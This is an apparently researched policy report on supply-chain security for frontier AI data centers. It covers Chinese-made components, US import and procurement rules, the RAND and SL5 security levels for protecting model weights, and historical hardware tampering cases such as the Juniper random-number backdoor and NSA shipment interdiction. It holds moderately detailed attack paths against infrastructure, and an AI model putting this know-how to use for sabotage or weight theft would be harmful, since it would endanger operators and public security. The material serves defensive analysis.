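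The Pentagon's notice asks companies about the financial burden, but neither law firm's summary gives a cost in dollars. 虎嗅网 cites a Citi estimate that the world market for aerospace and defense boards is only about $1.4 billion a year. A 50 percent price increase on all those boards would add $700 million. Tracing and certification could cost more than the boards. The Pentagon expects certifying a trusted assembler to take 8 to 16 months. The technology trade group ITI says commercial manufacturers rarely run separate lines for government customers, so the expense would spread to their other products. ITI wants 36 months after the final rule before the requirements apply to commercial products. American board makers, who would gain the orders, want no further delay.

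Citi expects the ban to affect less than 1 percent of demand for Chinese boards. A private frontier cluster can keep using them, even if its operator also sells services to the Pentagon, unless the cluster is part of a covered military system. Bills in Congress could affect commercial buyers more. They would give a 25 percent tax credit for buying American boards and substrates, and the House version adds $3 billion in aid. But to fill the extra orders, American board makers would need more materials and machines, and the country was down to a single source of copper foil in 2025.

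## Chinese-made optics, power, cooling, cameras and building controls

Besides its servers, a frontier cluster needs optical transceivers to connect the racks, and inverters, pumps, cameras and control systems to keep the building powered, cooled and guarded. An attacker who compromises this equipment could shut down the cluster or copy the model's weights. A shutdown is the more realistic danger because most of the equipment never carries model data. Transceivers are the exception, since they carry all the data that the servers exchange over fiber.

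The usual defense is isolation, which means putting the equipment on a network that can't reach the internet or the servers.

| Equipment | Chinese suppliers | Usual connection | What an attacker could do | What isolation doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | About two-thirds of units worldwide | Inside the cluster's own network | Cut many links at once, perhaps sample unencrypted data | Failures triggered from within the module |
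| Inverters and batteries | The largest makers worldwide | Often the maker's online service | Cut off on-site power | Hidden radios and preset triggers |
| Backup supplies | Strong in China, while Western brands lead elsewhere | Management network | Cut power to the servers | Preset triggers |
| Cooling and building controls | Mostly Western and Taiwanese brands outside China | Building network, with remote access for contractors | Overheat the servers or force them to stop | A dishonest contractor on site |
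| Cameras | About a third of the world market | Security network, sometimes the internet | Watch staff and screens, or break into other devices | Spying by someone with access to the recordings |

### InnoLight and its American suppliers

One Nvidia GB200 cluster needs nearly 18,500 transceivers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). The largest maker, China's InnoLight, had about 27 percent of the world's revenue from data center transceivers in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) ranks the American company Coherent second, with 17 percent, ahead of China's Eoptolink. Chinese makers together had about 60 percent of the revenue and shipped nearly two-thirds of the units.

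InnoLight's share may have grown since. Cignal AI, an optical industry research firm, puts InnoLight's share of a slightly different market at 34 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 25 percent a year earlier. The firm estimates that large American cloud companies account for more than 60 percent of InnoLight's business.

InnoLight and Eoptolink buy the fast signal-processing chips for their modules from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. They often assemble American orders in Southeast Asia, and InnoLight sells outside China under the brand TeraHop. Cignal AI asks whether a TeraHop module with a Marvell chip and Lumentum optics, assembled in Malaysia, would count as Chinese under a ban. A vendor ban would probably cover that module, but a location rule probably would not. If the fear is tampering, a vendor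 ban makes more sense here, since InnoLight would still design the module and control its production.

### What a module can see

The signal-processing chip in a transceiver cleans up the data stream at full speed. A much slower controller sets the laser's power and monitors the temperature. The switch communicates with this controller through a separate two-wire connection. LINK-PP's *SFP Compatibility Guide*, a vendor's manual, explains that the switch reads the module's identification before any traffic flows and may reject a model it doesn't recognize. This check won't detect tampering, because an altered module from the real maker still has the right identification.

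The controller normally can't read the traffic. It can switch off the laser, and in many modules it can also make the signal chip send test patterns instead of data. An attacker might also use the controller to send malformed responses over the management connection. If the switch's software mishandles them, this could give the attacker access to the switch, which handles far more data than one module. No public case of this is known.

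Cignal AI argues that there is "no bona fide security risk". It says transceivers have no outside management connection, unlike Huawei's telecom equipment, and cannot store or analyze data. The point about management is sound, but the one about storage is not true of every module. The blogger benjojo describes a one-gigabit-per-second module containing a small Linux computer with 512 megabytes of memory and 3.6 gigabytes of storage. At the 800 gigabits per second of a Vera Rubin link, that storage would fill in less than a twentieth of a second, and the processor would be far too slow to pick out anything useful.

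A malicious module could instead keep a tiny sample of the traffic, but the fiber from a module inside the cluster ends at another machine in the same building. Long-distance links out of the building usually need a different type of module, and Cignal AI reports that American companies and Nokia dominate that market. Chinese suppliers are therefore weakest in the modules that would be most useful for stealing data.

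Encrypting each link removes most of the remaining danger. A standard called MACsec encrypts data in the switch or network card before it reaches the module, and adds a code that reveals any change. The module then carries only scrambled data, though some addresses and the timing and volume of the traffic remain exposed. Because each switch decrypts what it receives, it can still do arithmetic on the data, but MACsec gives no protection against a compromised switch. Cignal AI says large cloud companies often require this encryption already. An operator that uses it on every link would gain very little secrecy from a ban on Chinese modules.

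But encryption can't keep a link working. If a maker hid a trigger in all its modules, such as a certain number of operating hours, thousands could fail within a short time. An operator would notice quickly but have trouble finding replacements, because so few companies make them. This risk seems a better argument for a ban than the fear of stolen weights.

### The drafted import ban

In early August 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Officials worried that Beijing could use the transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt service. InnoLight's shares fell as much as 16 percent the next day (Stanciuc's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026)). InnoLight replied that the FCC had issued no such document, while Eoptolink said it couldn't verify the report (TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers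 respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026)). The Pentagon had added InnoLight to its list of Chinese military companies in June, a designation InnoLight disputes (Electronics360).

In mid-September, the industry was relieved that the final version of the FCC's component rule left out transceivers (Kwon, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, 2026). But the omission was little evidence about the drafted ban, because the component rule covers only parts from companies already on the Covered List (Lee and Cheng, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, 2026). Later that month, members of Congress from both parties introduced a narrower bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems (AsiaOne, *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government*, 2026).

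The FCC was still working on the ban in mid-November, according to the Reuters story *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (AsiaOne, 2026). It hadn't discussed the ban publicly, and no ban is known to have taken effect by early December, so American operators can still buy new Chinese models.

Microsoft and several other companies had met White House officials to argue against the plan. John Miller of the trade group ITI warned that a ban could bring data center construction nearly to a halt and leave expensive AI chips idle for lack of modules to connect them. These companies want to keep buying the modules, but independent analysts also expect serious delays. Counterpoint thinks Western makers couldn't absorb the Chinese companies' volume within 12 to 24 months, and that new clusters might start several quarters late. Cignal AI expects replacement to take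 years. Most of the best lasers already come from outside China, so the shortage would be in factories that can assemble and test the modules. Applied Optoelectronics, an American maker, had $81 million in revenue from this market in the quarter when InnoLight had $2.6 billion.

Two of Reuters' sources said that officials were considering a ban only on modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second, four times the speed of a Vera Rubin link. Makers expect to increase production of these modules in 2028, and widespread installation would follow in 2029. Such a ban would give American factories time to expand and might avoid Chinese retaliation, but it would not protect the clusters that companies are building now. A ban on all new models could be too broad, since even a cheaper version of an existing 800-gigabit module might count as new.

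China could retaliate by withholding materials. Cignal AI notes that the lasers in optical modules depend on Chinese rare earths and other inputs, so even Western modules might become scarce. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies.

### Undocumented radios in inverters

AI data centers need inverters mainly to convert direct current from their own solar plants or battery storage to alternating current. Huawei is the world's largest inverter maker, with 29 percent of shipments in 2022 according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie, although it has left the American market. Owners usually connect inverters to the internet so the maker can monitor and update them, and use a firewall to block other traffic.

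In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take such equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. Over the previous nine months, they had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A cellular radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall.

Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who didn't name the makers, and it couldn't determine how many devices the experts had examined. Nobody published a photograph or technical analysis, or showed that anyone had used the radios. The US Energy Department didn't confirm the discovery. It said manufacturers often fail to document what their products can do, and undocumented functions may have no malicious purpose. For example, a maker might use one circuit board for several models and leave an unused radio on it. The Chinese embassy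 said the accusations smeared China's achievements.

That August, the US Federal Highway Administration partly confirmed this when it warned road agencies that undocumented cellular radios had been found in certain foreign-made inverters and battery controls. The agency didn't name a country or present evidence of hostile intent. Its warning makes the radios' existence fairly credible, but their purpose is still unknown.

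Shutting down an inverter remotely doesn't require a hidden radio. Reuters reported that in November 2024 someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a dispute between two suppliers. The ordinary connection for service and updates is probably a greater risk than hidden radios, because every connected inverter has one.

### The July restriction and the August exemption

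The FCC put foreign-made inverters on its Covered List on July 28, 2026. The agencies behind the decision warned that someone could remotely disable connected inverters, collect data through them or use them to gain unauthorized access, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The first definition of inverters covered two-way converters with a wireless or "similar" connection, which could have included some of a data center's backup power supplies.

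The FCC (2026) revised the entry on August 20, after a new finding by the Pentagon. The entry now clearly covers inverters with wired connections. Inverters that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit no longer count as foreign. That exemption has some security value, since the credit restricts help from companies tied to China and other countries of concern. The revision also excludes inverters that aren't designed to work in parallel with the public grid. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) concludes that ordinary backup power supplies and rectifiers in data centers are now less likely to be covered.

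The revised entry doesn't cover inverters with no connection to the grid. The Pentagon reasoned that these can't endanger the grid and that any harm would be "limited to local impacts". This makes sense for a rule meant to prevent blackouts, but local impacts are the main concern for the owner of a frontier cluster. Data centers that make all their own power depend most on their inverters, because they have no utility to fall back on.

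Until January 2028, inverter makers can apply for the same kind of conditional approval as router makers, which depends on a commitment to manufacture in the United States, according to *It Happened* by the law firm Stoel Rives. Substitutes for the listed models may be hard to find in the meantime. TaiyangNews' *US FCC Tightens Rules On Foreign Power Inverters* cites an official forecast that solar and battery capacity will grow by 58.6 gigawatts within a year in the United States, which relies heavily on foreign inverters.

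### Batteries, transformers and backup supplies

China made more than three-quarters of the batteries sold worldwide in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. The electronics that manage a large battery run software, unlike the cells, and an attacker who controlled those electronics could disconnect the battery or disable its protection against overheating. In December 2023 the utility Duke Energy disconnected batteries made by CATL, the largest Chinese maker, at a Marine Corps base in North Carolina after members of Congress objected. CATL called the security accusations false and misleading. Duke had said that the batteries weren't connected to the base's network. That isolation protects data, but a battery malfunction could still disrupt the base's power supply.

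Transformers, which step down the grid's high voltage, are mostly copper, steel and oil. They work without a network connection, although large ones often have connected sensors and devices that adjust the voltage. An operator could disconnect suspicious electronics and keep the transformer. Replacing the whole unit would take much longer, since Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at 128 weeks in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2019 the US government diverted a Chinese-built transformer to a national laboratory for examination. The government never published the findings.

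An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, runs the servers on batteries for the few minutes backup generators need to start. In many designs, all the servers' power passes through the UPS, so a hidden command could shut them down even while the grid was working. Huawei makes these systems, but Western buyers usually choose Schneider Electric of France or the American-run companies Vertiv and Eaton.

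Equipment from Western brands can also be insecure. In 2022 the security company Armis published three flaws in Schneider's smaller APC units that let an attacker take control of them over the internet. Some models accepted firmware without a proper cryptographic signature, so an intruder could install an altered version. Schneider released patches, but operators had the same reason to isolate these units as Chinese ones.

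### Pumps, chillers and building controls

In a liquid-cooled cluster, pumps move the heat from the chips to chillers or cooling towers. Vertiv, Schneider and Taiwan's Delta are among the leading suppliers, and Envicool of Shenzhen is trying to win American customers. A building-management system controls the pumps, fans and valves. The makers of these systems are mostly Western companies such as Siemens, Honeywell and Johnson Controls, although their products may contain Chinese parts.

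If cooling fails, operators have little time to react. If the loop holds 100 liters of water for each rack, and each rack gives off 200 kilowatts, heating the water by one degree Celsius takes 420 kilojoules, or about two seconds of the rack's heat. If the pumps keep running but the chillers stop, the water warms by 20 degrees in around 42 seconds. The chips then slow down or switch off to prevent damage, so the failure would probably interrupt a training run without destroying the servers. An attacker could do more lasting damage by chilling the coolant until moisture condenses on the electronics, or by raising the pressure until something leaks. Mechanical relief valves and alarms that don't depend on the control software limit both risks.

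Many building controls use old protocols that don't check who sent a command, so anyone who reaches their network can operate the equipment. Altered firmware in a plug-in module can also give an intruder lasting access to other devices, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Module Firmware*, part of a public catalog of hacking techniques. A controller's network card is an easy starting point because it may have its own processor, memory and operating system.

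Isolation works well here but is hard to maintain. Contractors want remote access to diagnose faults, and operators want the cooling to respond to the servers' workload, which requires some connection between the two networks. A one-way link, which physically lets data out but no commands in, is enough for monitoring. Contractors who need to change settings have to visit the site or use a remote connection that staff open only for the job.

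### Hikvision and Dahua cameras

Hikvision and Dahua, the two largest makers of security cameras, together hold roughly a third of the world market. Their products have had serious security flaws. In 2017 a researcher showed that a stranger could download the user names and scrambled passwords from many Dahua devices and log in with them. Dahua blamed a coding error and issued new firmware. A Hikvision flaw published in September 2021 was worse, because anyone who could reach a camera's web page could take complete control without a password. Hikvision released a fix, but nearly a year later the security firm Cyfirma found more than 80,000 cameras online without it.

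Watchful_IP, the researcher who discovered the Hikvision flaw, firmly rejected the idea that it was a backdoor ordered by the Chinese government. He thought nobody would build a backdoor that way. The flaw is still a good reason to distrust the cameras' software, whether or not somebody planted it.

A camera above the racks can record who enters, when the guards change and sometimes what a technician types, but it can't capture model weights. An intruder could attack other devices through the camera, but only if they share its network. Cameras are also the cheapest equipment in this section to replace, and the alternatives include Axis of Sweden and Hanwha of South Korea. Section 889 already gives federal contractors a reason to switch, and for anyone else a few hundred dollars per camera is little compared with $4 million for a rack.

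### From the pump room to the weights

An attacker who starts from a pump or a camera needs a path to the servers, and a flaw or password that works there, to steal weights. Proper isolation removes the path. The American retailer Target lacked that isolation in 2013, when intruders stole about 40 million card numbers. They began with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, whose access to Target's systems was meant for billing and project work, and didn't need to tamper with any refrigeration equipment.

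The most likely weak point in an AI data center is a cooling unit or power shelf that shares a management network with the servers' BMCs. Operators can put these devices on a separate network, or allow them only to send measurements to a single collection server. Either measure costs far less than replacing the equipment and also protects against flaws in trusted brands' equipment.

A shutdown needs none of these extra steps. For a single cluster, the cost is bearable. If 1,000 racks cost $4 billion and stay useful for five years, each idle day wastes about $2.2 million. An attack on many sites at once, perhaps during a war over Taiwan, would be more serious. In July 2024, a power line fault in Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power within moments, cutting demand on the grid by 1,500 megawatts. Grid operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage under control. A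 saboteur with access to enough backup supplies could cause the same thing on purpose.

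## Supply requirements proposed for high-security AI data centers

Most of the restrictions described so far cover a single vendor, country or type of equipment. Some security researchers instead start with the kind of attacker a data center must withstand, then work out requirements for the whole site, including its hardware suppliers. These proposals are not yet mandatory.

### RAND's five security levels

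*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out the security scale that several later proposals use. Researchers at RAND, a US research organization, interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale has five levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level adds to the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of hardware and suppliers |
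|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices that block malicious code |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | A review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Careful hardware sourcing, and suppliers about as secure as the AI company |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A source-code audit of all device hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware developed in-house or by an "extremely reliable source", with formal proofs for key components |

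Read literally, the SL5 requirement would exclude almost every supplier. Even Google, which designs its own accelerators, depends on TSMC to make them. Formal proofs help with the design of a chip, but they can't show that the factory built that design.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels concern only the theft of model weights, so a data center could meet SL5 and still contain power shelves that shut down on a hidden command.

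### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out as a first draft in March 2026. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and it covers sabotage as well as theft. It adds to NIST's general catalog of security controls, and for hardware supply it mostly refers to existing NIST guidance.

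Under this guidance, a company keeps an inventory of its suppliers, ranks them by how critical their products are, and buys from lists of approved bidders and manufacturers. It passes its security terms on to subcontractors and investigates suppliers four or five steps up its supply chain, much further than Part B of Section 889 reaches. The draft doesn't exclude any vendor or country by name. Reviewers consider foreign ownership along with everything else they know about a supplier.

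The most specific requirements concern accelerators. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer would test a sample of the chips to confirm that the rest of the server can't read a chip's protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity and configuration, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. Inspectors would also examine critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. Like ordinary factory tests, the acceptance tests could easily miss a hidden function.

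The draft would require accelerators to accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. The operator would still have to examine each update before installing it, because a malicious update could carry the manufacturer's own signature. The draft adds little on management controllers, leaving their startup checks to existing government frameworks. That seems a mistake, given how much of a server these controllers manage.

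Other measures limit what a tampered part could achieve. The site has no connection to outside networks, staff disable or remove every radio, and vendors' technicians are always escorted while they work. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. At an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, copying out a hypothetical two-terabyte model would take about 185 days. The limit holds even if every server is compromised, as long as the device that enforces it is sound. It can't prevent sabotage.

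### Government-owned sites

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, wants the US government to do part of this work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that companies will underinvest because they bear only a fraction of the harm. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer.

Under this plan, the Commerce Department would trace AI components from factory to data center, including the shipping routes and handling points where someone could tamper with the parts. The government could then draw up lists of trusted suppliers, supervise the use of foreign components and build a strategic reserve of critical parts. The Pentagon or the Energy Department would start with a small pilot site that runs finished models but doesn't train large ones. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government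 would own them and operate them with private partners.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report on protecting research ideas, adds that defense against the most capable states could require compartmentalized supply chains. One way would be to order parts without telling the supplier who will use them. This would cost little for standard components, and it would make it even harder for a sub-supplier to target one customer, which is already its main difficulty.

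### Which requirements bind anyone

In January 2025, President Biden signed an executive order that offered federal land for AI data centers. Only companies that accepted the offer would have had to meet security conditions and buy an appropriate share of American-made chips. President Trump revoked the order that July. His replacement order also offers federal land but is mainly about faster permits.

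Trump's AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for an American computing stack and for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure that supports AI, such as energy and telecommunications. This is a vendor rule in principle, but the plan is a policy statement and does not bind companies. The Commerce Department's data center measure could have put such a rule into effect, but the administration shelved it.

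The plan also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, which are still in preparation. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson is voluntary. It warns that competition for AI hardware has produced a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain, but leaves supply chains and personnel to a separate project. The agenda for a July workshop by NIST (2026) included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from NIST's own AI center, so the government had not yet settled on one approach. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, written by lawyers, predicts that NIST's work will be incorporated into federal contracts, as its earlier standards were.

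Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers supply chain risks such as counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. The most capable systems are to get protection similar to that of national security systems. The Pentagon must then make the framework binding on contractors that develop, deploy, store or host such AI.

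Section 1513 binds the Pentagon but won't bind its suppliers until the Pentagon changes its contract rules. *CMMC for AI?*, a law firm's alert (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026), notes that the requirements will enter those rules only once the framework exists, and the act sets no deadline for finishing it. Even then, the section won't directly apply to a contract manufacturer that only builds the servers. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy for the AI it uses itself. That policy must also address counterfeit parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

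The 2027 defense bill was still before Congress in early December 2026. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Judging by their titles, neither is mainly about where hardware comes from.

AI companies haven't filled the gap with their own commitments. Nevo complains that Google DeepMind's 2025 plan called for only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI's plan from the same year contained no concrete security commitments. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but contributing doesn't oblige either company to build to it.

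### The proposals item by item

RAND's benchmark is too general to compare in detail, and the Pentagon's framework has yet to take effect. The main difference between the other two proposals is that the task force assigns the work to the company, while Nevo assigns much of it to the government.

| Requirement | Type | Thiergart and colleagues | Nevo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded vendors | Vendor rule | Approved lists, with no vendor or country named | Lists of trusted suppliers, oversight of foreign components |
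| Approved assembly sites | Location rule | None named, but a change of factory is a reason to inspect | Possible investment in American production |
| Vetted staff | Check on people | Screening of hardware developers and key integrator staff | Screening of AI company staff, and only vetted people on site |
| Guarded shipping | Check on handling | Tamper protection, but no guards specified | A map of routes and handling points |
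| Parts lists | Information for any of the other rules | An inventory of suppliers and their products | Tracking of each component |
| Sampling and teardown | Check on the product | Tests on sample accelerators, X-rays of critical parts | Government test beds for AI hardware |
| Firmware signing | Check on the product | Manufacturer's signature required on accelerators | Research on proving which code a chip runs |
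| Spare parts | Protection against shortages | Several suppliers where possible | A national reserve |

Neither proposal gives the operator a veto over firmware inside the chip. An accelerator could require both the manufacturer and the operator to sign an update before running it. This would protect against a manufacturer acting under government orders, provided the operator could examine the code. It would also slow down urgent patches.

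### Buying 100,000 accelerators

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators built to Nvidia's Vera Rubin design would need about 1,390 racks, containing 25,000 servers and 50,000 accelerator boards. If each rack cost $4 million, as a current one does, the total would be about $5.6 billion.

An operator could buy much of the protection today. It could insist on assembly outside mainland China, guard the shipments, stock its own spares, choose cameras and cooling equipment from brands it trusts, and require its suppliers to be certified. TIA, an American telecom industry association, reports that a data center tender in Paraguay required registration under the association's supply chain standard for critical equipment. Western optical modules are scarce, but a single operator could probably reserve enough by paying more, which the whole industry could not do at once. American-made boards are harder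 to get. The order would take up five months of the Fort Worth plant's entire output, which is estimated at about 10,000 boards a month.

No accelerator on sale meets the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, depend on the server's processor to isolate their memory and check their code. They add that commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attack. The operator also couldn't get a reliable list of every small chip and bare board in 25,000 servers. Friedman (2023) reported in *CISA supply chain task force releases Hardware Bill of Materials framework* that even the formats for such lists needed work before companies could easily exchange them. A US government program that certifies trusted chip factories could help with some components, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

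Sampling is affordable but works only against broad attacks. If an attacker has altered 1 percent of the servers, or 250 machines, and inspectors always recognize an altered one, taking apart 300 servers chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At roughly $200,000 per server, this costs $60 million, about 1 percent of the price of the racks. If the attacker has altered only five servers, the same sample has a 6 percent chance of finding one. A 95 percent chance would require taking apart about 11,000 servers, nearly half the cluster. An attacker who needs only one well-placed server can therefore expect to escape a sample, so inspectors would have to check far more machines using X-rays and other tests that leave the server intact.

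The total cost and delay are known only roughly. Nevo's estimate of tens of billions includes buildings and guards, and neither proposal gives a separate cost for clean supply. The Pentagon's circuit board plan gives some idea of the delay, since certifying a single trusted assembler is expected to take 8 to 16 months. The SL5 Task Force hopes that companies that prepare early can later switch to full protection within six months.

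### Building fast and building securely

One objection to strict supply rules is that they would slow construction when American companies already can't get enough AI chips, a shortage that CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described in May. An operator that rejects a suspicious batch may wait months for another, and a company that accepts such delays alone falls behind its competitors. Congress addressed this objection in Section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against slower AI development.

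Thiergart and colleagues reply that the most important features can't be added later. Engineers have to design memory isolation into a chip before manufacturing begins, and a finished building is hard to shield against leaking radio signals. Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. He thinks this doesn't in itself slow anyone down.

The argument for planning early is convincing for chips and buildings, where a late change means starting again. In the 100,000-chip cluster, leaving finished racks idle for six months would waste about $560 million if they have a useful life of five years, more than nine times the cost of taking apart 300 servers. Planning early saves less on inspections, vetting and supplier reviews, because the operator has to repeat them for every new generation of hardware. Somebody also has to pay for the shielded building and the extra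 chip features, even if no operator ever turns on full protection.

A company under pressure to finish might also accept less than the standard requires and still call the site SL5. The task force's draft lets the company's own chief security officer accredit the site, and lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. Section 889 declarations have the same weakness. An outside inspection would add some delay, but without one a buyer or a government would have little reason to trust the SL5 label.

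## How much each kind of restriction reduces tampering risk

Restrictions on suppliers take money and time, so an operator who can't adopt all of them needs to know how much risk each one removes. Past attacks are a natural starting point, and they fall under the six routes described at the beginning: a vendor acting against its customers, an insider at the assembler, a sub-supplier, interception in transit, maintenance and updates, and accidental flaws.

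### A Swiss vendor with secret owners

The best-documented case of a dishonest vendor is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, American and West German intelligence jointly ran the company and rigged its machines from 1970 so they could read customers' messages. Its clients included Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, and none knew who owned it, according to a Washington Post account in the Daily Herald.

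A government that distrusted Washington and banned American vendors could still have bought from the Swiss company Crypto AG, and would probably have felt safer doing so because Switzerland was neutral. A ban on American factories would not have prevented the purchase either. Customers could have protected themselves only by building their own machines or finding the weakness in the ones they bought. The case shows that a vendor can betray its customers for decades, as supporters of vendor bans fear, but also that a buyer may not know which state is behind a vendor.

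There is no confirmed public case of an insider at an assembler altering servers. The 2018 reports of spy chips on Supermicro's boards might describe one, but they are disputed (Krebs on Security, 2018), and nobody has produced such a board.

In November 2016 the security company Kryptowire found that firmware on several Android phone models was sending users' text messages, contacts and call histories to a server in China. A sub-supplier, the Chinese software company Adups, had written the firmware. Adups said the code was meant for a Chinese manufacturer, and its lawyer called the code's presence in phones sold in the United States a mistake. A ban on particular phone brands would have missed this unless it also covered suppliers' software, which the FCC's component rule still doesn't cover.

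### Diverted shipments and an altered number

The best evidence of tampering in transit is an internal NSA newsletter that Edward Snowden leaked, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). In it, a department head explained that staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged the devices and sent them on. In one case, an implant connected back to the NSA after several months and gave it access to the customer's network.

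Engadget (2014) identified the device in the newsletter's photograph as a Cisco router. Cisco replied in its *Customer Recommendations* that the newsletter contained no information about specific Cisco products. Nothing in the newsletter suggests that Cisco helped the NSA. A foreign buyer who banned Cisco would have had to choose another brand, and the NSA could have intercepted that too if the shipment passed within its reach. Local manufacturing would have protected the buyer more, because the finished device would have travelled a much shorter distance.

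From September 2012 to December 2015, Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, distributed official software releases containing code that an intruder had changed. The software ran devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and the federal government was a customer. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the attack from dozens of releases.

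Such a device needs unpredictable numbers to choose secret keys. Juniper's devices used a generator designed by the NSA, which works with two points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. The generator starts with a secret internal number s, calculates the point sQ, and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then uses the horizontal coordinate of sP as the next s.

Anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can work out the next internal number from the output, because sP = d × sQ, and can then predict the keys that follow. The devices revealed 30 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, which left an eavesdropper only 65,536 possibilities to try. No publicly known method finds d for a given Q, but whoever picks Q can choose it so that they know d. In 2012 the intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another. Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed their own Q on it and decrypted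 its connections.

The output looked as random as before, so no test of the output could have revealed the change. An accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing that a second generator, which should have concealed the raw output, never ran. Matching the source code to the binary, as inspectors did in Britain, would also have missed the change, because the source code contained the altered number. An internal code review at Juniper found the change after three years, and the company never named the intruder.

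Neither a ban on Chinese vendors nor an American factory would have stopped this attack. If the officials' account is right, a ban on Huawei would have prevented the malicious update in Australia, because the spies worked through Huawei's technicians.

### Known flaws in trusted brands

Chinese hackers got into American phone companies without needing Huawei equipment. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies from 13 countries reported that the group often called Salt Typhoon was having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws in products from the American companies Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The agencies had not seen the hackers use any flaw unknown to the vendor, but they said they often lacked information about how the intrusions began.

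One of the flaws dated from 2018. Cisco concluded that the hackers had probably used it, along with stolen login details, against US telecom companies, according to WA SOC's *Cisco Publishes Known Exploitation Advisory* (2025). The security company Tenable found that 58 percent of the devices it scanned were still vulnerable to the 2018 flaw, but only about 3 percent to the flaw in Palo Alto's products (Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromising Global Networks*). The lower figure suggests that more customers could have fixed the 2018 flaw.

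The first management controller flaw that the US government confirmed attackers were using was in an American product. *A Historic First*, by Eclypsium, the company that discovered the flaw, explains that it let a remote attacker bypass the login in firmware from American Megatrends (AMI). NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalog of exploited flaws on June 25, 2025, and gave federal agencies three weeks to fix it or stop using the product. Eclypsium lists Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the server makers that use the firmware. A ban on Chinese vendors would have allowed all three, and the flaw did not depend on where their factories were.

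In August 2026 HD Moore of the security company runZero disclosed over a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo, Huawei and others. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that his scan found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet, 54 percent of which had at least one of these flaws. A month earlier, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) described more than 36,000 exposed controllers with a 13-year-old flaw.

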